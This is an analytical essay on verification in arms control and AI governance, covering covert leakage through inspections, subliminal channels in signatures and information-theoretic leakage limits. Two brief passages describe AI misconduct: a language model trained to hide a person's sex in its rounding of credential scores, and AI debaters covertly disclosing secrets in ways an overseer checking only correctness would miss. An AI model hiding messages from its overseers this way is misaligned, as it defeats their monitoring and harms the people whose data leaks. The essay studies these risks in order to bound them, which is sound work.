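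A chip can show roughly where it is by answering messages from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. The chip must also hold a secret key so the server can confirm that the right chip answered. In principle, the check reveals little more than the region the chip is in.

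On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips and claims that the technology to shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that Nvidia's chips had no such functions and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too.

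A buyer cannot easily confirm that answer. Modern chips contain billions of components, and a hidden function could stay inactive through every test. China faces the same certification problem as any host that uses equipment supplied by the other side. It also has a commercial reason to voice suspicion, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The public record does not show which motive matters more.

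In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Customers could choose whether to install it, which gives an honest owner more control over what leaves the data centre but also lets a smuggler decline. A compulsory check would be harder to evade, but it would also bring back the fear that someone other than the owner controls the chip.

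The United States also fears losses. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" *distillation*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The method is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

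Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

A company can do this copying by sending questions to a model over the internet and collecting the answers, so keeping foreign inspectors out of data centres would not prevent it. An inspector who obtained the model's weights would gain far more. A government that believes its rival is already copying its technology on a large scale is unlikely to accept even a small risk that an inspector will obtain them.

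### Which cases fit the trade-off theory?

The theory is best at explaining what states chose to limit. Negotiators limited battleships and missile launchers, which they could count from outside, and left out aircraft, soldiers and stored missiles. Lack of interest in arms control alone would not produce this pattern.

Fear of exposure also explains why governments that demanded inspections became cautious when they had to accept them. Besides the missile talks, Coe and Vaynman cite the American position on biological weapons in 1991. The United States had learned of an enormous Soviet programme and was not sure it had ended, but still opposed stronger monitoring of the treaty banning such weapons, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. Few governments have had a better reason to want inspections, so this refusal is strong evidence that the fear of exposure can outweigh the fear of cheating.

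The test ban only partly fits this account. Fear of espionage narrowed the choice of inspections, but domestic opposition and the wish to continue testing were also obstacles, and they outlasted the technical problem. Britain's fear of losing French confidence supports the broad claim that honest states have secrets to protect, although the harm would have been to an alliance rather than from a war with the inspector.

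Iran's case closely fits the danger at the center of the theory, because the United States, one of the states demanding access, had bombed the sites. But the model ends when conflict begins, so it offers little guidance on how inspections might restart between two rounds of bombing. The chip dispute fits less well because China and the United States have no agreement to verify, and a location check would help the United States enforce its own export rules. China would bear the risk and receive nothing in return, so it would have reason to object even if the check revealed only the chips' location.

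Coe and Vaynman's test of the theory also has a weakness. They judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what leaders believed at the time, but a decision to seek or avoid a treaty can shape those beliefs, as the Soviet reversal in the 1980s suggests. The arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the negotiations are few and the researchers selected them. A stricter test would rate the danger of an inspection before anyone knew whether the talks had succeeded.

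Iran may eventually provide a test of whether a state's refusal comes from fear or concealment. If Iran is refusing inspectors mainly because it fears attack, a credible end to the threats should make it more willing to admit them to the bombed sites. If the threats ended and Iran still offered no way to account for its uranium, concealment would become the more likely explanation.

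## What rules limit what inspectors can learn and pass on?

In November 2026, Iran asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential, a kind of protection that inspection bodies have offered for decades. Some of their rules restrict what inspectors may pass on, and others restrict what inspectors can see or measure. Restricting what they see protects the host better because it does not depend on anyone's honesty afterwards, but it can also make a violation easier to hide.

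### UN salaries and one-way intelligence

The UN had to rethink its rules in 1999, after newspapers revealed that the United States had eavesdropped on Iraq through UNSCOM. That January the Security Council asked Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, to chair a panel on how to restart inspections. Springer noted that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA.

Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that inspectors should keep all their existing rights and use them more intensively. The panel's proposed changes concerned whom the inspectors worked for and where their information went. The UN was to employ its own staff wherever possible and limit its use of "cost-free" experts, whom governments lent and paid. Intelligence was to flow only from governments to the inspectors.

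The panel also wanted specifications for all monitoring equipment, including power units, and independent procurement of new technology. Less than four weeks earlier, the Washington Post had reported that American technicians had allegedly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays, though the panel did not mention these antennas.

Most of the panel's advice on secrecy protected inspection plans and intelligence agencies' sources and methods, rather than Iraq. Iraq's protection came mainly from the one-way rule and a sentence against using the monitoring system for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions.

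The Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999. Its executive chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. His plan for the commission, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), put most staff on UN contracts under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars staff from taking instructions from any government and bars governments from trying to influence them. UN contracts removed the most obvious risk, that an expert on loan would report to the government paying their salary, but a government could still secretly recruit a UN employee.

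Intelligence could enter UNMOVIC only through Blix or a single office, whose head shared sensitive material only with Blix and the people he named. The plan repeated that the flow "must be one-way only", but it let the office discuss tips with the agencies that supplied them and indicate what would interest UNMOVIC. An agency can also learn from the questions inspectors ask. For example, if they ask whether the trucks at a certain depot match its satellite pictures, the agency learns that there are trucks there and that the inspectors care about them.

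### UNMOVIC in Iraq, 2002–2003

According to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002), only a quarter of the 270 members of the team that Blix prepared to send to Iraq in November 2002 had worked for UNSCOM. They came from 44 countries and included 27 Americans and 13 Britons. The UN paid them all, using 0.8 per cent of an Iraqi oil fund.

The newspaper also reported that governments had provided about half the staff, but a British minister told Parliament that the UN recruited all of them directly (Hansard (2002)). Governments may have put forward candidates whom the UN then hired. If so, these people may still have felt they worked for their governments, even though the new contracts changed who paid them. When Iraq's foreign minister asked for a guarantee that there would be no spies, Blix replied that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated"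 and promised to dismiss any who were discovered.

The United States and Britain meanwhile considered rules that would have undone much of this. Their first draft of the resolution that sent inspectors back, published by the campaign group CASI, would have let any permanent member of the Security Council ask for a place on any inspection team, recommend sites to search and receive a report on the results. They never formally submitted this draft, and the resolution the Council adopted left the choice of inspectors to UNMOVIC and the IAEA.

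Iraq gave the new inspectors much better access than it had given UNSCOM. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council in January that they had entered every site they wanted to see, including presidential sites and private homes, and that access had been prompt in all but one case. They eventually carried out about 700 inspections. Saddam was also under threat of invasion, so the better access doesn't show that the staffing rules had reassured him.

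Saddam's public statements suggest that the rules did not reassure him. In a speech on 6 January he accused the inspectors of "pure intelligence work", according to RFE/RL (2003). He complained that they were listing Iraqi scientists and gathering information about army camps and legal military production. CBS News' *Saddam Sees Spies In Disguise* noted that he offered no specific evidence. Blix told the Council that he might not defend every question an inspector had asked, but that the questions did not serve intelligence purposes.

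Both men could have been describing the same questions, because UNMOVIC needed the names of weapons scientists to interview them, and a hostile intelligence service would have wanted the same list. Blix later took the Iraqi concern seriously. The IAEA Bulletin (2004) describes Saddam as having a valid fear that inspectors would tell foreign agencies where his conventional weapons were and so provide targets. The one-way rule addressed this fear only if people obeyed it.

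An UNMOVIC staff member may have broken these rules. About two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, showed Blix photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix believed they could only have come from inside UNMOVIC, but Wolf would not say how he got them. In the Mail & Guardian's *Blix* (2004), Blix suggested that a staff member might have handed them over, though he thought this unlikely, or that someone might have broken into the secure fax. He also suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home in New York, but he had no conclusive evidence.

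Blix had taken precautions. A UN team swept both places for microphones, and couriers carried the instructions for surprise inspections. But he learned about the photographs only because an American official chose to show them to him.

Iraq also objected to aerial surveillance. UNMOVIC planned to use a U-2 on loan from the United States, and in January Iraq was refusing to guarantee the plane's safety unless the UN met extra conditions. A one-way rule offers little protection when a government owns the camera, because it can look at the pictures before or after handing them over.

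Nothing like the 1998 listening device has come to light from UNMOVIC's time in Iraq. Its rules probably stopped governments from running inspectors openly, but the photographs suggest that some of its information still left the UN.

### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the host more control over what inspectors see. Any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state, even if that state never declared the site.

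The United States had once proposed a much more intrusive system. Its 1984 draft would have allowed unimpeded access to any place a government controlled, and became associated with the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal", according to a US Army article. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in August 1987, the United States faced the prospect of such inspections on its own soil, and it later backed away from the demand. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan put forward a joint draft on challenge inspections, according to a Federation of American Scientists timeline. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, called the retreat a unilateral concession but acknowledged that it helped speed up the negotiations.

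The result was *managed access*, in which the host must let inspectors in but can negotiate what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the steps for an undeclared site:

1. The accusing state names the site and explains its concern. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. No citizen of either state may serve on the team.
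2. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. The host takes the team to the site within 36 hours. If the two sides cannot agree on the boundary within another 72 hours, the host's version stands, but it must include the whole area the accuser asked for.
4. The host lets the team inside no later than 108 hours after it landed.

A host that uses every permitted delay has about five days between the warning and the first inspector's entry. It can use the time to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also admit only one inspector to certain rooms, or let the team inspect only some of the buildings, with the team choosing which ones.

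Letting inspectors choose a sample of buildings to enter reduces leakage without letting the host steer them. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors pick five at random, leaving the other 15 closed. If one building holds a secret laboratory, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering it. If the illegal work occupies four buildings, they have a 72 per cent chance of entering at least one.

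Under managed access, a host that hides something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. This makes it harder for a cheat to use secrecy as an excuse, although the two sides may disagree about what is reasonable.

Some information still gets out. The host must give the team a map or scale drawing of the site, and a cover shows the size and shape of what is under it. The accusing state may also propose an observer, and the inspectors keep the observer informed of their findings. In a fictional case for a 2002 workshop, the observer was a chemist from the US Department of Defense. The delay also helps a cheating host, because inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

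Britain tested the method on its own government facilities. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports the lessons that John Walker of the Foreign Office drew from these trials. Walker concluded that a host that prepared carefully could offer some form of access to even the most sensitive building. Hosts who were too helpful made inspectors suspect they were being led.

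This is encouraging, but trials of this kind used teams of about ten people, and British officials were not facing an enemy. By 2021, no state had requested a real challenge inspection under the convention. Tucker suggested that governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and provoking an inspection in return. Managed access therefore remains untested between adversaries in the cases negotiators designed it for.

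### Instruments that report less than they measure

The host can also restrict what the inspectors' instruments report. To find out whether a plant has made nerve agent, inspectors may take a sample and put it through a gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals, and a mass spectrometer, which breaks each one into fragments. The pattern of fragments identifies the chemical. A full analysis could also expose a company's catalyst or an unpatented drug.

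The convention therefore lets the host limit the analysis to checking whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or the substances they break down into. Software compares each pattern with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. Matches can still reveal something about lawful business, since some listed chemicals, such as phosgene, have large civilian uses. The instrument also measures the whole sample before the software hides most of the result, so the host needs to make sure no one leaves with the raw data.

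A short list also means a cheat can evade detection by using a chemical that isn't on it. Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists until 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Before then, an analysis restricted to listed chemicals could have missed them. Adding chemicals to the library would help inspectors catch more violations, but they would also learn more about honest factories.

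Inspections under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would face the same problem with radiation measurements. A gamma-ray detector identifies radioactive isotopes by the energy of the rays they emit. Near a military site, a full reading might show what fuel a reactor uses or what material a laboratory has handled. Inspectors can instead use detectors whose software reports only isotopes that could point to a nuclear explosion. Some of these, such as xenon-133, also come from reactors and medical isotope plants, so even a restricted reading may reveal unrelated activity.

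Limiting the detector matters because the inspectors could search such a large area. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) describes a team of up to 40 people who could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days, on foot and from the air. The treaty lets the host declare restricted sites covering up to 50 square kilometres in total, where it can limit or refuse entry. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's executive council would have to approve the inspection, which protects the host against accusations that few others believe.

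The test-ban organisation would also have to share more than other inspection bodies do. The OPCW and the IAEA assess technical evidence themselves and report their conclusions, so they can keep much of the raw data confidential. Coxhead and Jepsen explain that the test-ban organisation has no mandate to judge compliance. It would send the inspection report to every member state, and each would do its own analysis. This guards against a biased inspectorate, but it also lets the host's rivals see everything in the report.

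### Covers, escorts and quotas

American and Russian inspectors spent decades visiting each other's nuclear forces under the strategic arms treaties. The last of these, New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads after the host had covered each one. The covers hid the warheads' surfaces and exact shapes but left their number visible.

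Covers that hide the shape of warheads can also make them hard to count. Under the earlier START treaty, American inspectors complained that some Russian covers kept them from confirming that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. A tighter cover makes the warheads easier to count but reveals more of their shape.

Escorts stayed with the inspectors to keep them from wandering off or leaving something behind. Under START, an escort took any photograph that inspectors wanted as a record of a disputed point. Quotas limited how often each side could inspect, but not how much an inspector could learn from one visit to a base. Covers and escorts did not protect the locations that each side had to declare.

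*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements. But Baker counted violations that the systems missed, not secrets that inspectors stole, and successful spying would rarely appear in such a record. The United States and Russia kept accepting inspections for years, which suggests that they found the losses tolerable. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so neither side used its inspection rights in the almost six years before New START expired.

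Uranium enrichment plants needed a different compromise. They use thousands of linked centrifuges, whose design is valuable to competitors and to states that want a bomb. But an operator could secretly produce weapons-grade uranium by changing the pipes between the machines, and inspectors who stayed outside the centrifuge halls might not notice. In 1983 a group of countries with an interest in the technology agreed on *limited-frequency unannounced access*, which let IAEA inspectors enter the halls at about two hours' notice and follow an agreed route. At a plant of moderate size, they could do this between four and twelve times a year.

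The short notice gives staff time to cover sensitive equipment, but not enough to undo a large change in the pipes. This works because hiding a violation at an enrichment plant takes much longer than hiding the secrets. A five-day delay, as at an undeclared chemical site, could give a cheat time to rearrange the pipes. Inspectors on the route can still see roughly how many centrifuges there are, their size and their arrangement.

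### What an inspector remembers and a device records

Inspection bodies also rely on secrecy rules for whatever their staff do see. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, which may be much less than the life of an industrial process or a weapon design. The director-general can discipline those who break the agreements and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation accepts no liability for an employee's breach, so a company that loses a secret cannot claim compensation from the OPCW.

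Hosts can screen inspectors beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* require the OPCW to send members the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and a state can reject a candidate. This helps keep out known intelligence officers, but not people an agency recruits later or whose ties to it are secret.

Other rules limit the records that inspectors take home. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can keep particularly sensitive design documents on its own premises and have inspectors read them there. During challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may not seek or record clearly irrelevant information, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. But a trained engineer can walk through a workshop without taking notes and sketch the machinery that evening, and the host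 would have no way of knowing.

These rules therefore deter spying much less than they seem to. In Aumann and Lindell's terms, their deterrence factor is close to zero unless someone can detect a breach. Even then, the punishment falls on the inspector, and the government that received the information keeps it.

Hidden equipment is harder still to control, because a device can meet a specification of the kind Amorim's panel wanted and also do something else. The host can search the inspectors' baggage and insist on keeping every instrument after the visit. If the host supplies the instruments, it no longer has a problem certifying that they won't reveal its secrets, but the inspectors have a problem authenticating that they give true readings. Engineers who design information barriers for nuclear warheads have tried to build one machine that satisfies both sides.

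## How much can a verification system leak, and how is a limit set?

A machine that both sides have approved can still carry a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered one way to do this in 1978, when the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles. The scheme would have let Moscow learn how many of 1,000 silos held missiles, but not which ones (Simmons 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*).

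The cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh gives more detail on ScienceBlogs. Trucks would shuttle between the silos, some carrying a missile and others a dummy load, so that an observer could not tell which silos were full. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with a transmitter, a Soviet-built cryptographic module and sensors to detect a missile. When Moscow queried a unit, the reply would be "missile" or "no missile". More than 100 "missile" replies would mean that the United States had broken the agreed limit.

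### A second message in the signature

Moscow had to be sure that every reply came from a genuine unit, so each reply needed a *digital signature*, a check value that Moscow could verify but Washington could not forge. Simmons realised that such a signature could conceal a second message. Cryptographers call this a *subliminal channel*.

Suppose the signing method allows two valid signatures for every reply. American officials checking an outgoing reply see the word "missile" and a valid signature. Moscow, whose engineers built the module, also sees which signature the module used. That choice carries one hidden bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

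One bit can show whether a missile is in the northern or southern half of the field, which cuts the candidate silos from 1,000 to 500. A second bit leaves 250. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 places, enough to identify one silo. For this to work, the module must have information that identifies its silo, such as a serial number that Moscow has matched to a place.

Simmons recalls that the earliest channels could carry only a couple of bits. At that rate Moscow would have needed about five replies from the same unit to locate it. By 1998 a signature made with the most popular methods could hide a couple of hundred bits, enough for 20 silo numbers.

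A complete map of which silos hold missiles contains much more information than the location of one missile. There are about 2^464 ways to choose which 100 of 1,000 silos are full, so specifying the right one takes about 464 bits. A ten-bit leak is only 2 per cent of the map, but it could reveal one missile's exact position.

The danger also depends on what the attacker wants to do. The next table assumes that the 100 missiles are in randomly chosen silos and that Moscow can use the hidden bits in each "missile" reply to identify which part of the field the reply came from.

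| Hidden bits in each reply | Candidate silos for one missile | Silos Moscow must hit to destroy all 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5 | About 31 | About 965 |
| 7 | About 8 | About 560 |
| 9 | About 2 | About 190 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

Each bit of leaked information halves the work for an attacker searching for a single missile. An attacker who plans to destroy the whole force gains almost nothing from the first five bits, but the last few make the attack feasible.

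Accounts of the episode are hard to reconcile. In Schmeh's version, the SALT II treaty limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. Schmeh reports that a knowledgeable reader doubted this because the treaty required no such cut. Schmeh wonders whether Simmons confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. Simmons also dates the scheme to 1978, a year before the two governments signed SALT II.

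The seriousness of the flaw is also in doubt. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the scheme, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. According to Simmons, the United States never used the scheme because of its high cost. Schmeh could not determine exactly how the original channel worked, because Simmons wrote the history 20 years later from notes that even Simmons no longer understood.

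The discovery does not depend on those details. Simmons concluded that any redundant information in a message, including error-correction data, may leave room to hide another message. Leeway in an honest answer may do the same. *πCreds* (2026) describes a system in which a language model examines a person's private data and issues a credential, such as a score for expertise in a type of product. An attacker could train the model to round men's scores to even numbers and women's to odd ones. Each score would still be a reasonable judgement, but it would also reveal the person's sex.

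The best defence is to allow the device only one valid output in each case. If each reply has only one valid signature and each measurement only one correct rounding, the host can check the output before releasing it and detect any departure from the rule. This is harder when the answer is a matter of judgement.

### Measuring what an inspector learns

To limit leakage, the host first has to measure it. The standard measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing some data reduces uncertainty about a secret. If Θ is the secret, X is the data and p stands for probability, then

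I(Θ; X) = Σ p(θ, x) log₂ [ p(θ, x) / (p(θ) p(x)) ],

where the sum covers every possible secret θ and every possible reading x. If the data have nothing to do with the secret, p(θ, x) equals p(θ) p(x), every logarithm is zero and nothing leaks. A hidden bit that reliably shows which half of the field a missile is in carries one bit of mutual information. If it is wrong 11 per cent of the time, it carries only about half a bit.

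When all candidates are equally likely, a leak can be measured by counting how many remain. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), a test of whether language models reveal personal details more precisely than they should, takes the logarithm of that number and rescales it so that 0 means no disclosure and 1 means disclosure of the exact private value. On this scale, learning which half of the 1,000 silos holds a missile scores only 0.10, although it rules out 500 silos.

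Macdonald and Kemp thought mutual information was not enough to measure leaks in warhead inspections. It assumes that the inspector already has correct beliefs about how common each design feature is, and a host would have little left to protect from an inspector who knew that much. They also rejected measuring the fall in the inspector's own uncertainty, because that uncertainty also falls when the inspector becomes convinced of a wrong answer.

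They measured instead how far a reading moves the inspector's beliefs towards the truth. In their model, Θ is a property such as a warhead's isotopes or explosive yield, which varies slightly from one warhead to another. Let p be the true probabilities, which only the host knows, and q the inspector's beliefs. If a warhead's true value is θ, a reading x teaches the inspector

log₂ [ q(θ | x) / q(θ) ] bits,

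where q(θ) is the inspector's belief in the true value before the reading and q(θ | x) is the belief afterwards. A misleading reading gives a negative number. Averaged over all warheads and readings, this becomes

expected learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p(X) ‖ q(X)).

Macdonald and Kemp call the mutual information *natural learning*. They call the other term *corrective learning*, because it measures how wrong the inspector was about which readings to expect. It equals D(p(X) ‖ q(X)) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)], which is zero if the inspector expected the right mix of readings and positive otherwise.

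Suppose, for example, that half of an arsenal has design A and half has design B, and that a test shows which design a warhead has. Natural learning from the first test is one bit. An inspector who had believed that only 10 per cent of the warheads had design A would learn 3.32 bits from seeing an A and 0.15 from seeing a B. The average for the first warhead tested is 1.74 bits, of which 0.74 comes from correcting the inspector's mistake.

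The host can calculate natural learning from its knowledge of the warheads and the instrument, but it can only guess what the inspector believes. Corrective learning is never negative, so natural learning is a lower bound on the average total. The total has no general upper bound, because the corrective term could be infinite if the inspector had thought a certain reading was impossible. A high figure for natural learning can therefore show that a method is unsafe, but a method with a low figure may still leak too much.

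An inspector who starts with a badly wrong estimate may learn a great deal from the readings and still end up knowing less than a colleague who started with a good one, so such an inspector is not necessarily the most dangerous.

Macdonald and Kemp tested the measure by simulating 10,000 warheads. Each had one numerical property, which averaged 40 across the warheads, with a standard deviation of 7. A simulated inspector began by treating all values in a fixed range as equally likely, then took up to 100 readings, which had the random variation typical of radiation counts.

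They then compared each measure with the error in the inspector's best estimate. On average, their measure and the fall in uncertainty tracked the error about equally well. In individual cases their measure did much better, with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.45 for the fall in uncertainty. The inspector's uncertainty fell after almost every reading, even when the reading made the estimate worse.

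The difference was clearer when the simulated host added a secret random number to each reading. The inspector knew only the range of likely numbers, and the inspector's estimates settled an average of 9.5 away from the correct mean. The inspector still became increasingly confident, which registered as learning on the uncertainty measure, but Macdonald and Kemp's measure fell in almost all cases.

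This second simulation also shows when the lower bound fails. The bound assumes that the inspector understands how the readings depend on the warhead. If a secret scrambling step makes this assumption false, the formula gains a third term, which the host subtracts, and the total can fall below natural learning. Both simulations used one invented property, so they support the measure but do not show how much a real inspection would leak.

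### When an average is not enough

A device with a low average leak can still have a small chance of revealing an entire warhead design. Suppose a design takes 1,000 bits to describe and every possible design is equally likely. One device always reveals the same ten bits. Another reveals the whole design one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Both leak ten bits on average. A spy who uses the first device still faces 2^990 possible designs, while a spy who uses the second has a 1 per cent chance of getting the complete design.

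*Min-entropy leakage* separates these cases. It compares a spy's chance of guessing the whole secret in one attempt before and after a check:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance after / chance before).

By this measure, the device that always reveals ten bits leaks ten bits. The one that occasionally prints everything leaks about 993, because it raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 2^1000 to about 1 in 100.

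*Differential privacy* sets a limit that holds whatever the inspector already believes. It requires that changing one protected detail change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the permitted privacy loss. This ε is unrelated to Aumann and Lindell's deterrence factor. If ε is 0.1, the change can make an output at most about 11 per cent more likely. Designers usually meet the limit by adding random noise to the output.

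A treaty check cannot give this protection to everything about the host, because its output must differ sharply between a host that complies and one that cheats. It can protect details that vary between compliant hosts, such as which 100 silos are full. Reporting the exact total protects that detail without any noise, since moving a missile to another silo doesn't change the total. A radiation reading that varies with the warhead's design would need noise to protect the design, but the noise could also make a fake harder to detect.

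Losses add up when inspectors repeat a check. Under differential privacy, ten checks with a loss of 0.1 each have a combined loss of up to 1, so one detail can change the probability of a set of outputs by a factor of up to 2.7. After 100 such checks, the factor can reach about 22,000. These are upper limits, and the real loss may be much smaller. Macdonald and Kemp found that inspectors usually learn less from each further measurement of the same warhead, because they already know part of what it shows.

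Accurate answers do not prevent this accumulation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses exchanges in which AI systems argue a question before a judge. Under its assumptions, small changes in the arguments can disclose confidential information while hardly affecting how often the judge accepts the answer, so a supervisor who checked only whether the answers were right would miss the disclosure. It grows at least in proportion to the length of the exchange, until little remains to be learned.

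### Counting the possible answers

A series of *n* pass-or-fail answers has 2^*n* possible combinations, so it can carry at most *n* bits of mutual information with the secret. It also cannot multiply a well-informed spy's average chance of guessing the secret by more than 2^*n*. Both limits hold even if the inspector chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

Macdonald and Kemp's figure can exceed this ceiling. In the example, the inspector learned 1.74 bits from one answer, although the answer contained only one bit of data. The rest came from how wrong the inspector had been.

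A host can calculate the ceiling without estimating how likely each answer is, but it needs those estimates to calculate the average. *Market tallies* (2026), a paper on how little a market must announce for people to trade efficiently, also distinguishes the number of possible announcements from the information they convey on average. The two criteria can favour different designs. If an honest host passes 99 per cent of its checks, 100 independent answers carry about eight bits on average, compared with a ceiling of 100. A host that suspects tampering should still plan for a leak of 100 bits, because a corrupted device could signal through deliberate faults.

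How much the answers can reveal also depends on who chooses the questions. If one missile is hidden among 1,024 silos, an inspector who may ask about any group of silos can find it in ten questions by halving the candidates each time. If the inspector can only name one silo at a time, ten tests and, if they all fail, a final guess give an 11 in 1,024 chance of identifying the right one. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) proves the general rule that an inspector who can only test complete guesses has a chance of at most (*n* + 1) / 2^*k* of naming a *k*-bit secret after *n* tests. Answers to related questions can raise that chance quickly, because each independent bit they reveal about the secret doubles it until the inspector is certain. A treaty that fixes the number of questions but lets the verifier word them therefore leaves much of the leakage uncontrolled.

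Some leakage is unavoidable, because a useful answer must differ between honest hosts and cheats. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) describes a method for showing that a person wrote a text without disclosing records of the writing process. Each of the method's checkpoints reveals one bit, accept or reject, so adding checkpoints makes forgery harder but leaks more. In a treaty, a device could run all the checkpoints privately and report one combined verdict. A cheat would still have to pass every checkpoint, and the verifier would receive only one bit. However, an honest host that failed could not tell from the verdict which step had gone wrong.

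Instruments with more detailed outputs can leak much more information. A radiation spectrum with 1,000 channels, each recording a count from 0 to 1,023, could carry up to 10,000 bits. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) warns that spectra contain so much information that it is difficult to prove none of it is sensitive. Its method gives inspectors counts at and away from a resonance, but never a spectrum. Two counts, each from 0 to 1,023, could carry at most 20 bits.

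These ceilings hold only if no other information escapes. If a device can also refuse to answer, each check has three possible outcomes and a ceiling of about 1.6 bits. If an inspector can distinguish 16 response times, the timing can add as many as four bits to each answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that breaking off an exchange can also reveal information.

One way to deal with such *side channels* is to list them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that an AI service processed a customer's request correctly, specifies what its zero-knowledge proofs do not hide, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of replies, errors, model updates and a public log of outages. The design withholds any running count of all requests because customers could use it to estimate how busy the service was.

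A rival state may reject a list that a company's customers would accept. Daley notes that outages and chip availability could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A public outage log helps customers tell an ordinary failure from a failed check, but it could also show a hostile government when its rival's systems were down.

### Large secrets and small ones

A *leakage budget* is a limit on the total information that a verification system may reveal over its life. The basic estimate of total leakage is the number of checks multiplied by the most bits each could reveal, plus an allowance for side channels.

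Suppose that 100 data centres each report pass or fail once a day for ten years. That is 365,000 answers, so the overt output can carry at most 365,000 bits. An AI model with a trillion 16-bit weights is 1.6 × 10^13 bits, about 44 million times as much. The answers could never leak a useful share of the weights, but a corrupted system could use them to send 36,500 10-bit silo numbers.

The table gives the size of each secret and how long it would take to send over a 1,000-bit-per-second channel. The memo is an invented example with 3,000 characters per page.

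| Secret | Approximate size | Time to transmit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new training method works | 1 bit | A thousandth of a second |
| Which of 1,000 silos holds a certain missile | 10 bits | A hundredth of a second |
| Which 100 of 1,000 silos are full | 464 bits | Half a second |
| A 50-page memo on a training method | 1.2 million bits | 20 minutes |
| A trillion 16-bit model weights | 1.6 × 10^13 bits | About 500 years |

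No single limit on leaked bits can protect both the weights and the smaller secrets. A limit of a billion bits would keep 99.99 per cent of the weights from leaking, but would allow the memo to be leaked 800 times. Protecting a silo's location would require a limit below ten bits, which would permit only nine pass-or-fail answers during the life of the treaty.

The two kinds of secret therefore need different protection. The host can protect weights by limiting the total volume of data that leaves the building. A slow enough connection does this even if the equipment has hidden functions that the host has not found. The limit should leave some margin, because a spy may not need a perfect copy. A version that stored each weight in four bits would be a quarter of the size of a 16-bit original, although it might perform less well.

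To protect a secret such as a location or a training idea, the host must control what information can affect the answers. It can keep the secret away from the device, agree on the questions beforehand and recalculate each answer before releasing it. Combining answers also reduces how much can leak. One verdict a month for all 100 data centres would take only 120 bits over ten years, but the verifier might wait a month to hear of a violation and would not learn which site was responsible. Even 120 bits could carry 12 silo numbers if someone had tampered with the device.

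Macdonald and Kemp suggest that a host could measure separately how much the verifier learns about each property, and give more weight to the properties it most wants to protect. They expect the host to keep these weights secret, since an adversary could learn from them where to look. A negotiator may therefore have to insist on a low limit for one measurement without being able to explain why.

### How stored data can reveal more later

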